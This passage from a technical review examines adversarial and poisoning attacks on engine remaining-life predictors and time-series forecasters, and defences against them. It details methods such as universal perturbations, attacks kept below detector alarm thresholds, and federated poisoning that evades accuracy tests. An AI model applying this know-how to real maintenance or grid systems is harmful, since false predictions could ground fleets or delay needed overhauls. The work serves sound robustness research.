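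Budgets of 0.05 to 0.2 raised the model's error by less than 5%, but on a scale of 0 to 255 they are at most 0.08% of the range. Krishan and colleagues call the model "inherently robust" to smaller changes because of these results. The same study also attacked a forecaster of household electricity use, whose inputs ran from 0 to 1, so a budget of 0.2 was 20% of the range. FGSM raised that model's RMSE by 298%, against 12.3% in earlier work by Mode and Hoque on the same household data. Krishan and colleagues present this as proof that their attack severely compromises the model, but they averaged the readings by day and the earlier work averaged them by hour, so the two percentages can't be used to compare the strength of the attacks.

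### Recent studies and poisoned training

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 have tried to shift a trained model's RUL predictions by changing its inputs. The experiments above all stop at the prediction or the class label. *ConfGuard*, which reuses Basak and colleagues' 2021 attack, follows the attack through an AI agent to the maintenance decision the agent sends out. Its literature review found no earlier work that had done this.

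*Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (Mitra, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) tested poisoned training data in federated learning, where several operators train a shared model by sending parameter updates to a server instead of pooling their data. One of four simulated operators was malicious. In 30% of its training windows, it set the last reading of one compressor temperature to 3.5 standard deviations below average and relabelled the engine as healthy, with 125 cycles left. When the server simply averaged the updates, the same false reading made the trained model's fault classifier miss 94.9% of engines within 30 cycles of failure. Without the false reading, the model's RMSE was 16.86 cycles, compared with 16.59 for an honestly trained model, so an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the problem. The 94.9% figure applies only to the fault classifier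 and doesn't show how many cycles the false reading added to the predicted RUL.

A cruder attack, in which the malicious operator reversed its update and multiplied it by ten, gave an RMSE of 84.03 cycles in all five runs and a NASA score of about 710,000. The attack probably made the model predict zero remaining life for every engine, the most extreme underestimate possible. With labels capped at 125, predicting zero for every FD001 test engine would give an RMSE of 84.6 cycles and a score of about 340,000. FD001 supplied half of the test engines, so the total score fits a model that outputs zero for all of them. Mitra and colleagues instead connect the score to the penalty for reporting engines as far healthier than they are. Predictions of zero would ground the whole fleet and be obvious at once.

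## What changes when one attack must move many predictions?

An attacker who computes a separate change for each input can adapt it to the model's error on that input. Often, though, one change has to move many predictions, some of which may be too high and others too low.

Suppose the attacker can alter one sensor reading that appears in two windows. In both, the prediction rises by 40 cycles per unit of the reading, but the signed errors are +3 and −3. As derived earlier for a single prediction, the gradient of the squared error is 2d∇f. The two gradients therefore cancel, whereas those of the upward objective add up:

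$$2(3)(40) + 2(-3)(40) = 0, \qquad 40 + 40 = 80.$$

With a budget of 0.05, the upward attack raises both predictions by 2 cycles, and the errors become +5 and −1. FGSM on the total squared error leaves the reading unchanged. No shared change can increase the size of both errors, so the best one would raise the total squared error from 18 to only 26, while two separate changes would raise it to 50.

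For several windows, the squared-error gradient is the sum of 2dᵢ∇f(xᵢ), so each window's gradient is weighted by its existing error dᵢ. Suppose four windows have the same gradient of 40 and errors of −12, +3, +3 and +3. The one large underestimate outweighs the three small overestimates and the sum is −240, so the attack lowers all four predictions and makes three of them more accurate.

The upward objective weights windows too, but by how steeply their predictions respond. On the levelling-off curve used earlier, the slope at a prediction of 62.5 cycles is more than five times the slope at 119.1, so mid-life engines would largely determine the attack.

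Upward gradients can also cancel. If raising the reading raised the first prediction but lowered the second, the upward gradients would be +40 and −40. The squared-error gradients would then both be +240, so a single change could increase both errors. The upward objective prevents conflicts caused by errors with opposite signs, but not conflicts caused by predictions that respond to the same change in opposite directions.

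### Universal perturbations

The extreme case is a universal perturbation, one fixed change applied to every input. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) introduced the method for image classifiers. Its algorithm goes through training images and combines small changes that each move one image to the classifier's decision boundary. The resulting pattern also worked on new images and on other networks. Any wrong label counts as a success, so the objective has no direction. In their attack on turbofan models, Basak and colleagues replaced the boundary with a threshold 10% above the true RUL, which gave the objective a direction.

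Another approach is to maximise the average objective over many inputs. *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* (2026), which studies networks that recover messages from noisy transmissions, does this with repeated gradient steps:

$$U_{k+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\Big(U_k + \eta\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla J_i(x_i + U_k)\Big).$$

Here U is the shared change, η is the step size and Π_ε brings the result back within the budget. If Jᵢ is the model's output, the attack raises the average prediction. If Jᵢ is the squared error and the model is linear, the direction of the first step depends on the sign of the average error, and the step is zero if the model has no average bias.

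The attacker should add the gradients across inputs before taking their signs. In an example from *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation* (2023), one input has gradients of −0.01 and 0.70 for two values, and the next input has 1.00 and −0.01. If the attacker takes a sign step for each input in turn, the steps cancel, even though one of the two opposing gradients for each value is negligible. The summed gradients are 0.99 and 0.69, so both values should go up.

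A few inputs can also dominate the average. The usual loss for classifiers has no upper limit, so one badly misclassified image could in principle account for the whole objective. *Universal Adversarial Training* (2018) therefore caps the loss for each image, and *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) uses a similar cap against what it calls a "winner-takes-all tendency". Squared error has no upper limit either. If it were capped at 400 for an RUL model, any error beyond 20 cycles would add nothing more to the loss, but errors of opposite sign below the cap could still cancel. Basak and colleagues' algorithm has a one-sided version of the cap, since it skips any window already over its threshold.

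Some methods for classifiers don't carry over directly to regression. The standard objective, according to *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025), replaces the true labels with the labels the model predicts for clean inputs. The regression equivalent measures the error from each clean prediction, so the zero-gradient problem described earlier affects every input at once.

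The channel-decoder study's second method, UAP-PCA, avoids cancellation by using the second-moment matrix of the gradients, which averages the products of their components. Reversing a gradient's sign leaves these products unchanged, so gradients of +240 and −240 reinforce each other. As with the eigenvectors discussed earlier, the matrix doesn't determine whether to add or subtract the resulting pattern. For a regression model, that choice may decide whether most predictions rise or fall.

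### One reading in 80 windows

Even an attacker who targets a single engine has to use the same altered readings for many predictions. If the model uses windows of 80 cycles, each reading enters the window as the newest value, moves back one place each cycle and drops out after 80 predictions. An attack computed separately for each window may require up to 80 different false values for that one reading.

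An attacker who controls a sensor can supply only one value for each reading. Someone who intercepts each window just before it enters the model could supply all 80 values, but the engine's recorded past would then change from cycle to cycle, and a simple comparison of successive windows would reveal the changes.

Part of the conflict comes from the objective. If the model overestimates RUL by 3 cycles in one window and underestimates it by 3 in the next, a squared-error attack may need to raise a shared reading in the first window and lower it in the second. An attack that only pushes predictions up avoids this conflict but can still face others. Suppose a network predicts a shorter RUL when a temperature rises faster. Lowering the reading at the end of a window makes the rise look slower and increases the predicted RUL. In a later window that starts with the same reading, lowering it makes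 the rise look faster and decreases the predicted RUL.

*Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* deals with both kinds of conflict by storing one change p_t for each moment in the series. Its attack repeats four steps:

1. Add the current changes to the whole series and cut it into overlapping windows.
2. Compute the gradient of the squared error for each window.
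3. For each moment t, add up the gradients from every window that contains it.
4. Move p_t by a small step in the direction of the sum's sign, and keep it within 10% of the original reading.

The full version builds these steps into the momentum iterative method. The researchers tested it on four forecasting models with windows of 96 steps. For comparison, they made ordinary attacks consistent by picking one of the conflicting values at random for each moment. On average, the unified attack increased the mean squared error by 10.9% on data from electricity transformers, 25.7% on electricity consumption and 9.5% on road traffic. The best of the other attacks raised it by 6.4%, 8.4% and 3.1%. Picking values at random is a weak way to resolve the conflicts, however, and some of the attacks adapted this way made one model's traffic forecasts more accurate.

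The cost of consistency is clearer from the increases in mean squared error for one of the models, TimesNet, on the traffic data:

| Attack | Different values allowed in each window | One value per moment |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.9% | 3.8% |
| PGD | 59.6% | 2.8% |
| Up or down, chosen for each window | 105.3% | 1.2% |
| Unified attack | – | 15.5% |

Most of the damage done by the ordinary attacks depended on giving the same reading different values in different windows. When each reading could have only one value, the attack that chooses up or down for each window lost the most effectiveness, possibly because it pushed neighbouring windows in opposite directions. Pushing every window in the same direction might work better, but the study didn't test this. Its own attack uses squared error as the objective, which increases whether a prediction moves above or below the truth. Replacing squared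 error with the model's output in step 2 would give a consistent upward attack.

The same problem affects some of the RUL results. An attack on only the final window of each engine involves no conflict, but Kundu and colleagues' curves for engine 17 show predictions from many overlapping windows. If they computed a new attack for each window, no single false sensor record could have produced those curves.

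Step 3 of the unified attack uses windows that end as many as 95 steps after the reading, so the attack suits a stored record rather than live data.

### Attacking only some of the time

*INTARG* (2026) describes an attack on live data that alters fewer than 10% of time steps. The target is a convolutional network that forecasts household electricity use one step ahead, along with a range in which the true value should fall. The attacker records the recent widths of this range and attacks only when the current width is in roughly the top tenth of them. The attacker uses FGSM, BIM or BIM with momentum, all of which maximise error regardless of whether the forecast moves up or down.

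The paper reports an increase in error of up to 2.42 times relative to another attack, not to the clean forecasts. With BIM and a budget of 0.05, the RMSE on attacked steps was 0.241, compared with 0.100 for an attack that altered a similar share of steps without using the widths. At a budget of 0.15, the ratio fell to 1.6, and on a second dataset it fell from 2.2 to 1.1.

The paper describes the model as most confident at the chosen moments, but a wide range normally means an uncertain forecast. Some of the advantage may therefore come from measuring the error at moments that are harder to predict.

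An occasional attack on RUL predictions may work in one direction but not the other. Suppose a workshop overhauls an engine as soon as its predicted RUL falls to 30 cycles. One false low prediction is enough to trigger an unnecessary overhaul. To delay a necessary overhaul by 20 cycles, the attacker has to keep the prediction above 30 in every one of those cycles, because a single unaltered prediction would trigger it.

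### Forecasts of many future steps

A forecaster that outputs the next 24 or 96 values gives the attacker more to choose from than up or down. The attacker may want to shift the whole forecast, tilt its trend or change its shape. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* covers these aims with one formula. Foundation models are trained on data from many fields so that they can forecast a new series without further training. The target for step τ is

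$$y_{\text{target},\tau} = a\,f_\tau(x) + c(\tau),$$

where f_τ(x) is the clean forecast. For a clean forecast of 100, 90, 80 and 70, the study's four types of target could look like this:

| Target | Setting | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | a = 1.2 | 120, 108, 96, 84 |
| Flipping | a = −1 | −100, −90, −80, −70 |
| Drift | c(τ) = 5τ | 105, 100, 95, 90 |
| Local offset | +20 at steps 2 and 3 | 100, 110, 100, 70 |

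Adding a constant c at every step would shift the whole level. The target determines the direction of the change. Drift moves predictions up or down depending on the sign of its slope, while flipping lowers positive values and raises negative ones. Flipping reflects values around zero, whereas Kortmann and Cramer's mirror target for electricity prices reflects them around the day's mean. On unscaled data, flipping could therefore set impossible targets, such as negative demand.

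Because the targets start from the clean forecast, the model's existing errors don't influence the attack. With a squared-error loss, the forecast steps furthest from their targets get the most weight in the gradient. In the drift example the gaps are 5, 10, 15 and 20, so the last step initially gets four times the weight of the first.

The next table gives the study's relative error deviation (RED), here the average share of the distance to the target that PGD removed. A negative score means that the forecast moved further away:

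| Target | TimesFM | Moirai | TimeMoE | UniTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip (a = −1) | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| Halve (a = 0.5) | 0.70 | 0.60 | −0.13 | −0.76 |
| Double (a = 2) | 0.62 | 0.32 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Drift (smaller slope) | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.15 | −0.17 |
| Offset in the last quarter | 0.29 | 0.01 | −3.76 | −6.16 |

The attack moved Moirai's forecasts about as far down as up, by 30% of the clean forecast's size when halving and 32% when doubling. Moirai's score for halving is still almost twice its score for doubling, because the target for doubling is twice as far from the clean forecast. The attack moved TimesFM's forecasts much further up than down, by 62% compared with 35%, even though the score for doubling is lower.

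The negative scores are also misleading because they reflect a failed search, not the model's resistance to the best possible attack. A score of −6.16 means that the forecast ended up about seven times as far from its target as before, while leaving the input alone would have scored zero. According to the study, large budgets can cause oversteering. Keeping the best result from all the steps, rather than the last, would have prevented negative scores.

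When PGD maximised the error without aiming for a direction, TimesFM was by far the most vulnerable model. Its average error increased by 15 to 49 times its clean value, depending on the dataset, while no other model's increased by more than 1.7 times. The gradient was evidently a poor guide to TimeMoE's weaknesses. That model looked robust to PGD, but a black-box attack that tried random directions did more damage on all eight datasets.

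The study describes some of its perturbations as minimal, but these averages include changes of up to a full variance of the input. Variance is in squared units, so the relative size of these changes depends on the scale of the data. For a series with a standard deviation of 10 kilowatts, a setting of 0.25 would allow changes of 25 kilowatts, or 2.5 standard deviations. If the same series were in megawatts, it would allow only 0.0025 standard deviations. Standardising every series first avoids this problem.

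### Matching a shape by its frequencies

Matching a forecast to its target one step at a time may miss features such as a daily cycle. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fre-CW*, therefore also compare frequencies. A Fourier transform describes a series as a sum of waves, in which slow waves represent the trend and fast ones represent abrupt changes. Their attack minimises

$$\alpha L_{\text{freq}} + (1-\alpha)\big(\lVert\delta\rVert_2 + \text{MSE}(f(x+\delta), y_{\text{target}})\big),$$

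where α sets the weight of the frequency part, L_freq. This part measures how far the altered input's waves are from the original's, and how far the attacked forecast's waves are from the target's. The printed equation for L_freq uses the clean forecast instead of the target, which would discourage the attack from changing the forecast at all. The algorithm in the same paper uses the target, so anyone reproducing the attack should follow that.

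With a budget of 0.25 on normalised data, the attack reduced the mean absolute distance to the target from 0.358 to 0.198 on one set of transformer data, while PGD reduced it to 0.262. Without its frequency part, the attack reached 0.210, so most of the improvement over PGD came from the rest of the method.

The attack aims for forecasts above the truth, because its target is the true future value plus 10% of that value's absolute size. On normalised data, this raises a value of 1 to 1.1 and a value of −1 to −0.9, and leaves a value at the mean unchanged. But the target is very close to the truth. On another of the datasets, the clean forecast's mean absolute error was 0.336, while a forecast that hit the target exactly would have an error of only about 0.1 or less. The attack can therefore approach its target by correcting the model's mistakes, and some of the attacked forecasts may have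 been more accurate than the clean ones. Adding the shift to the clean forecast instead of the true value would avoid this problem, and the attacker wouldn't need to know the future.

Feng and colleagues also ran a version that maximised the error against the true values in either direction. They report that it beat the older attacks, but FGSM and PGD both caused larger errors on one of the two datasets.

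### Staying below a detector's alarm threshold

*Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) limits the attack to changes that a detector would not flag. State-space models carry a hidden state forward from step to step. The model in this study also feeds its predictions back in as inputs, so an early error can grow. If the error grew by 5% at each step, it would be about ten times as large after 48 steps.

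The attacker maximises the squared error over the whole series, an objective that favours neither higher nor lower predictions, without raising the detector's false-alarm rate. The formula uses a single attack sequence, so the attack is consistent across overlapping windows. The algorithm, however, attacks each 84-hour window separately and stops before the detector's score crosses the alarm threshold. The main test used 50 moments spread over a year, so its windows didn't overlap.

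In that test, the model forecast one customer's electricity use for the next 12 hours. Its mean absolute error rose from 46 to 225 kilowatts with a detector that gave four or five false alarms a month. With a different detector, which gave two or three a year, the error rose to 108 kilowatts. Both models had already been trained on attacked data.

The study's second attack does have a direction, and it uses no gradients. It assumes that scaling the input scales the forecast by about the same factor. The detector raises an alarm when the length of the forecast's error vector exceeds a threshold. If m is just below that threshold and the forecasts are normally accurate, the attacker can multiply every input value by approximately

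$$1 \pm \frac{m}{\lVert y \rVert_2},$$

where y is the list of true future values. If its length is 2,000 and m is 400, the factor is 1.2 for an upward attack or 0.8 for a downward one. The attacker doesn't need the model, but does need a good estimate of the future values.

On daily counts of US births, the scaling attack raised the mean absolute error from about 379 to 922, while PGD hardly changed it. PGD was a weak search here because it used a small step size, though the paper presents the difference as a strength of the scaling attack.

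Scaling the inputs works when they are the same quantity as the output. But an RUL model takes in temperatures, pressures and speeds and outputs cycles, so raising every reading by 20% has no predictable effect on the result.

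## Do defences protect against both overestimates and underestimates?

If the attacker's budget is large enough, no defence can prevent both large overestimates and large underestimates in an accurate RUL model. Suppose a healthy engine and a worn one have clean predictions of 120 and 20 cycles, and their windows differ by at most 0.2 in every reading. The window halfway between them is within 0.1 of both, so an attacker with a budget of 0.1 can turn either engine's readings into it. If the model predicts 70 cycles for that window, the attacker can lower the healthy engine's prediction by 50 or raise the worn engine's by 50. If it predicts 20, this attack cannot raise the worn engine's prediction, but it can lower the healthy engine's by 100. The two shifts always add up to at least 100 cycles. Training can change how they are divided, but it can lower this minimum only by bringing the two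 clean predictions closer together.

### Training on attacked inputs

In adversarial training, the most common defence, researchers attack each training window and teach the network to predict the true value anyway. With squared error, the network's parameters minimise the average of

$$\max_{\delta}\,\big(f(x+\delta)-y\big)^2.$$

Write S for ‖∇f(x)‖₁, the steepness of the model at x. If the model is close to linear within the budget, this maximum is

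$$(|d|+\varepsilon S)^2 = d^2 + 2\varepsilon|d|S + \varepsilon^2S^2.$$

The last two terms penalise steepness, and a less steep model's predictions move less in both directions. So in a linear model, pushing each example only one way still protects against both kinds of attack.

A nonlinear network may respond differently to attacks that raise its prediction and attacks that lower it. If the clean prediction is 62 and the true value is 60, training uses the altered window that raises the prediction to 66 and never the one that lowers it to 58. Similar engines with the opposite error may provide the missing downward examples, but not where most errors have the same sign. A model that tends to overestimate near failure will therefore be trained mostly against upward attacks there.

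It also matters when the researchers compute the attacks. Heinrich and colleagues greatly strengthened a wind-power network with adversarial training that recomputed the attacks at every step. The direction of attack on an example can then change during training, because once a prediction has dropped below the truth, the next attack pushes it further down. If researchers instead compute the attacks once, on the undefended model, every example keeps its original direction. Attacking each example both upwards and downwards and training on the worse result would remove this dependence.

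### Did RobustPdM's defence work?

Kundu and colleagues computed their training attacks once, on the undefended networks. For the CNN under PGD with restarts, they report that the attack added 33.61 cycles to the RMSE before ordinary adversarial training and 0.76 afterwards. They also propose "approximate" adversarial training, which averages gradients over batches and replaces groups of the network's weights with quadratic approximations. With this method, they report that the added error fell from 30.98 to 0.59 cycles. Both starting figures describe the same undefended network, so they should be equal. The RMSEs they give for that network are 45.38 with the attack and 7.92 without, a difference of 37.46, which matches neither figure.

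More seriously, they never say they recomputed the test attacks for the defended networks. Without that step, the results show only that a defended network can withstand attacks designed for the undefended version.

Their tests with larger budgets suggest that the step was missing. At a budget of 1.3, the defended GRU had an RMSE under PGD with restarts of only 9.21 cycles after ordinary adversarial training and 8.05 after the approximate version. This budget probably exceeds each sensor's whole range, so an attacker could give every worn engine the readings of a healthy one. Any model that can tell the two apart would then make very large errors, so an RMSE of 8 or 9 cycles can't be the worst case.

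FGSM at the same budget gave an RMSE of 5.65, lower than the 5.90 the paper reports for the GRU on clean data after approximate training. One possible explanation is that the attack reveals the direction of the old network's error. An attack computed from the true RUL adds a pattern to the readings when the old network overestimates and subtracts it when the old network underestimates. A network trained on such examples can learn to recognise the pattern and correct for it without becoming any less sensitive to a new attack.

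Kundu and colleagues also argue that their approximation helps because an attacker may not know about it, but a white-box attacker would. Their claim that it makes models 11 times more robust than ordinary adversarial training seems to come from subtracting two ratios. For the CNN under BIM, ordinary training cut the added error by a factor of 43 and approximate training by a factor of 54, leaving errors of 0.54 and 0.37 cycles, a difference of 0.17 cycles. The paper doesn't report whether these errors were overestimates or underestimates.

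### Learning to correct for the attack

In their 2024 study of soft sensors for growing silicon crystals, Guo and colleagues found that ordinary adversarial training made the model much less accurate on clean data. They proposed domain-adaptive training, which splits the network into a feature extractor and a predictor. The method trains a separate classifier to detect from the features whether an input has been attacked. It also trains the feature extractor to make the classifier fail while keeping the predictions accurate, so that the predictor receives similar features from clean and attacked inputs.

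The table gives mean absolute errors in thousandths of the crystal-quality measure:

| Input | No defence | Ordinary adversarial training | Domain-adaptive training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.2 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Momentum attack, also used in training | 3.1 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Attack guided by a physical model | 4.1 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Iterative "directly attack output" | 11.4 | 5.6 | 4.4 |

After ordinary adversarial training, the model was more accurate on two kinds of attacked input than on clean input. If the training attacks had pushed most predictions the same way, the model could have learned to subtract that shift from every prediction, leaving its clean predictions wrong in the opposite direction. Guo and colleagues attribute the lower clean accuracy to learning too much from the attacked samples, and don't report whether the errors were overestimates or underestimates.

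The directional attack, "directly attack output", remained the most damaging. Domain-adaptive training cut the error it caused by more than half, but that error was still over four times the error on clean data. Guo and colleagues give this attack less weight because it shifts predictions too far to be practical, but an attacker could make the shifts smaller by using a smaller perturbation budget. All the attacks were computed on a substitute model, so the tests measure resistance to transferred attacks, not to an attacker who knows the defended network.

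### An asymmetric loss adds a margin

Models trained to avoid late predictions might seem naturally resistant to upward attacks. Suppose that an asymmetric loss lowers every prediction by c cycles, so that the new model is f_c(x) = f(x) − c. The constant cancels out of any shift:

$$f_c(x+\delta)-f_c(x) = f(x+\delta)-f(x).$$

The gradient is also unchanged, so the same altered readings move the prediction just as far, but from a different starting point. If the original model is exactly right and the attacker can move its prediction 20 cycles either way, a margin of 10 cycles cuts the largest overestimate from 20 cycles to 10 but increases the largest underestimate from 20 to 30. An operator could get the same protection without retraining by overhauling engines at a predicted RUL of 40 cycles instead of 30.

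Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, make the same point about their guarantees for regression models. If the outputs have no upper or lower limit, adding a constant to every prediction doesn't change the largest possible shift. If the outputs are limited, the largest possible shift depends on the original prediction, because a prediction near the lower limit has little room to fall.

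A real asymmetric loss need not lower every prediction equally, and should lower them most where the model is least certain. If that is early in an engine's life, the highest predictions fall furthest and the model's output changes less in response to its inputs. For example, multiplying every prediction by 0.8 would reduce the shifts an attack causes in both directions by 20%.

Experiments have not yet shown whether this happens in RUL networks. Abdullah's network showed no clear bias towards underestimates despite being trained on the NASA score, but Abdullah did not evaluate its robustness to sensor noise.

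An asymmetric loss could do more in combination with adversarial training. In the opening example, suppose that training includes the halfway window twice, once with the worn engine's true value of 20 and once with the healthy engine's 120. With ordinary squared error, the best single prediction is 70. If overestimates count four times as much, it is

$$\frac{4\times20+120}{5}=40.$$

The attack could then raise the worn engine's prediction by only 20 cycles but lower the healthy engine's by 80. This works only if the training attacks push worn engines' predictions up and healthy engines' predictions down. Attacks that push each prediction further in the direction of its existing error may not do that.

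### Making the model smoother

Another approach is to limit how quickly predictions can change. A model is Lipschitz continuous with constant K if its output never changes by more than K times the change in its input. When the budget applies to each input value, this means

$$f(x)-K\varepsilon \;\le\; f(x+\delta) \;\le\; f(x)+K\varepsilon.$$

The limit is the same in both directions, although the actual shifts may be smaller on one side. With a K of 200 cycles per unit and a budget of 0.05, no attack can move a prediction by more than 10 cycles. But a model with a very small K can't distinguish healthy engines from worn ones. Nguyen and Raff note that a constant function is perfectly robust, but it is useless because it predicts the same remaining life for every engine.

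They therefore penalise only changes that look too large to be legitimate. The allowance for legitimate change is the nearest-neighbour difference in labels described earlier. For each training example, they sample 100 random changes Δ, within a radius proportional to the distance to that neighbour, and average the penalty

$$\begin{cases}(f(x+\Delta)-f(x))^2 & \text{if } |f(x+\Delta)-f(x)|>|y-y_{\text{neighbour}}|,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

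If an engine has a label of 60 cycles and its neighbour 52, the allowance is 8. A shift of 7 cycles up or down adds no penalty, while a shift of 9 either way adds a penalty of 81. The penalty doesn't depend on the model's current error, so it treats both directions alike. The gradient penalty that Nguyen and Raff use for comparison matches the middle term of the adversarial-training formula, 2ε|d|S, so it depends on the error and almost disappears for examples the model already predicts well.

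Nguyen and Raff tested the method on small networks with a budget of 0.1 on normalised inputs. Their attacker knows the weights of the model under attack. The table gives the mean squared error in each dataset's own units, with PGD as the attack:

| Predicted quantity | No defence, clean | No defence, attacked | Regularised, clean | Regularised, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 14.7 | 48.9 | 14.8 | 25.0 |
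| Number of murders | 1,840 | 2,010 | 252 | 287 |
| Position of a CT scan slice | 94 | 522 | 145 | 321 |
| Malware risk | 0.067 | 0.322 | 0.062 | 0.251 |
| Ship's gas-turbine compressor wear | 0.00034 | 0.0173 | 0.00031 | 0.0118 |
| Ship's gas-turbine turbine wear | 0.00014 | 0.0132 | 0.00016 | 0.0127 |

The method beat the alternatives on every task except malware, where the gradient penalty reduced the error to 0.157. On the murder data, most of the improvement came from a far better fit to clean data. The results are weaker on the gas-turbine tasks, which are the closest to RUL prediction. For compressor wear, the error under attack was still 38 times the clean error. For turbine wear, the improvement was much smaller than the variation between training runs. Nguyen and Raff plot the size of the shifts but not their direction.

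Random sampling may also work poorly on long sensor windows, because the effects of random changes to many inputs mostly cancel out, as they do with PGD's random starts. With 560 inputs that matter equally, random changes could shift a network's prediction by about 1 cycle, well within an allowance of 8, even though an attack could shift it by 41. Nguyen and Raff concede that their samples may not adequately cover the region where the damaging inputs lie.

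Smoothness can also protect only up to a theoretical limit. Peng and Yang proved that the lowest achievable error under attack is, up to constant factors, the ordinary error of learning from limited data plus a term that depends on the size of the attack and the smoothness of the true function. The second term makes no real difference until the attack exceeds a critical size. Beyond that size, the best method has to average over wider neighbourhoods, which loses some detail but makes the predictions more stable.

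### Certified upper and lower limits

A certificate is a guaranteed limit on how far any attack within a budget can move a prediction. Zhang and Frank's method uses randomised smoothing, which replaces the model f with g, its average prediction over many noisy copies of the input. The noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. From the noisy predictions they estimate two quantities: their variance C, and the length G of the gradient of g. If R is the Euclidean length of the largest permitted change, the prediction can then move by at most

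$$\Delta(R)=RG+\sqrt{C-\sigma^2G^2}\,\sqrt{e^{R^2/\sigma^2}-1-R^2/\sigma^2}.$$

This gives an upper limit of g(x) + Δ and a lower limit of g(x) − Δ. The first term of Δ is the shift in a linear model, and the second allows for the worst curvature consistent with the estimates.

As an example, suppose a model with 560 inputs gives a smoothed prediction of 62 cycles, with σ = 0.5, G = 10 and a standard deviation of 10 cycles in its noisy predictions. A budget of ε per input corresponds to R = ε√560. The limits are about 58 and 66 cycles for ε = 0.01, and 51 and 73 cycles for ε = 0.02. For ε = 0.05, Δ is more than 150 cycles, which makes the certificate useless.

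An operator sees only the readings that arrive, which may already be false. The certificate still helps, because if the false window is within R of the true one, the true one is also within R of the false one. Suppose the model predicts 45 cycles with a Δ of 11. If any change to the readings was within R, the prediction from the true readings must lie between 34 and 56. If the airline overhauls engines at 40 cycles, an operator worried about an upward attack would use the lower limit and overhaul now, while one worried about a downward attack would use the upper limit and wait. The operator must still choose between the two risks, but the certificate shows how large a safety margin each engine needs.

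Zhang and Frank tested the method on a model that estimates people's ages from photographs, allowing a shift of 6 years. The average certified radius over 100 images was 2.15, compared with 0.82 for an earlier method, which certified nothing for 59 of the images. Each image had 12,288 values scaled from 0 to 1, so a radius of 2.15 covers every attack that changes each value by up to about 0.02. But the noise had a standard deviation of 0.75. With so much noise, the model may predict similar ages for many people, which would make its predictions easy to certify but less useful.

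The guarantees are also statistical, so they can fail. In a test on rotated handwritten digits, the PGD attack broke the guarantee on 2 of 100 images, once with a change only 0.39 times the certified size. Where a comparison was possible, the attack needed a change 3.4 times the certified size on average, so most of the certified sizes were cautious.

Other researchers compute limits from the network's structure instead of from noisy samples. Pal, Manzanas Lopez and Johnson (2023) did this for a C-MAPSS network in *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis*. They calculated, layer by layer, a set containing every output the permitted inputs can produce, and checked whether the set's lower and upper ends were within 10 cycles of the true RUL.

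With one sensor altered at one cycle, only 13 of 100 time steps passed. The average share of each interval that overlapped the permitted band was also 13%, so the intervals at the other 87 steps must have been entirely outside the band. The clean predictions at those steps were therefore already more than 10 cycles wrong, and the low pass rate mainly reflects an inaccurate model. Reporting failures at the upper and lower ends separately would have shown whether its predictions were too high or too low.

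Pal and colleagues left out the case where all sensors change at all cycles, because the computation took too long. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes an RUL network for aircraft components among its benchmarks, but its robustness tests alter only 2 to 16 inputs, by 5 to 40%, while an attacker who can rewrite a whole window controls hundreds of inputs.

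In *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions*, Campi, Carè and colleagues (2025) train a model that outputs a band instead of a single number. They add several altered copies of each training example and penalise the copy that falls furthest outside the band, above or below. These copies are chosen in advance, so they can cover both directions, unlike attacks that follow the current error. Campi and colleagues use the training data alone to calculate limits on the probability that an attack will put the true value outside the band. This probability combines misses on both sides, so an operator who mainly fears overestimates would need a one-sided version.

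### Preparing for an attacker who pushes up

If the defender knows which way the attacker wants to push, training can take that into account. In *Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis*, Benfield, Vuong and Zemkoho treat the problem as a game in which the defender moves first. The defender chooses the weights of a linear model. The attacker then alters some of the data to bring each prediction as close as possible to

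$$y_{\text{target}} = y+\nu, \qquad \nu>0,$$

which is above the true value. The altered data must stay similar to the original. If several changes serve the attacker equally well, the defender assumes the one that causes the largest error. This arrangement, in which one optimisation problem contains another, is called a bilevel model.

The researchers tested the bilevel model on wine-quality ratings and house prices. They attacked 10% of the test examples, trying to push predictions two standard deviations above the truth. The model had a lower mean squared error than ordinary linear regression and an earlier game-based method, but only when the attacker controlled few of the training examples. It did best when the attacker controlled one example in the wine data and two in the housing data. With many more, the advantage mostly disappeared.

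The training objective gives the attacker's examples as much total weight as all the others combined, and the attacker's one bottle counted as much as about 3,900 unaltered ones, so the result may depend heavily on which bottle it was. The printed formula also computes the test attacks from "initial" weights, which are apparently not those of the defended model, so these tests have the same weakness as RobustPdM's.

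All the attacks pushed predictions up, so the experiments don't show what happens when an attack pushes them down. In a linear model, smaller weights would reduce the shifts equally in both directions. Lowering all the predictions would only add a margin against overestimates, as an asymmetric loss does.

### Checking the predictions over time

Remaining life should not rise without a repair, so an operator can treat a sudden increase as a warning. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (2026) builds a form of monotonicity into the RUL model under stated conditions, but does not use a solver to prove it. A check for increases can catch the start of an abrupt upward attack, but not the start of a downward attack, because operators expect predictions to fall. If the software never lets the displayed RUL increase, a downward attack becomes more powerful, since a single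 false low prediction caps every later displayed value until the next repair.
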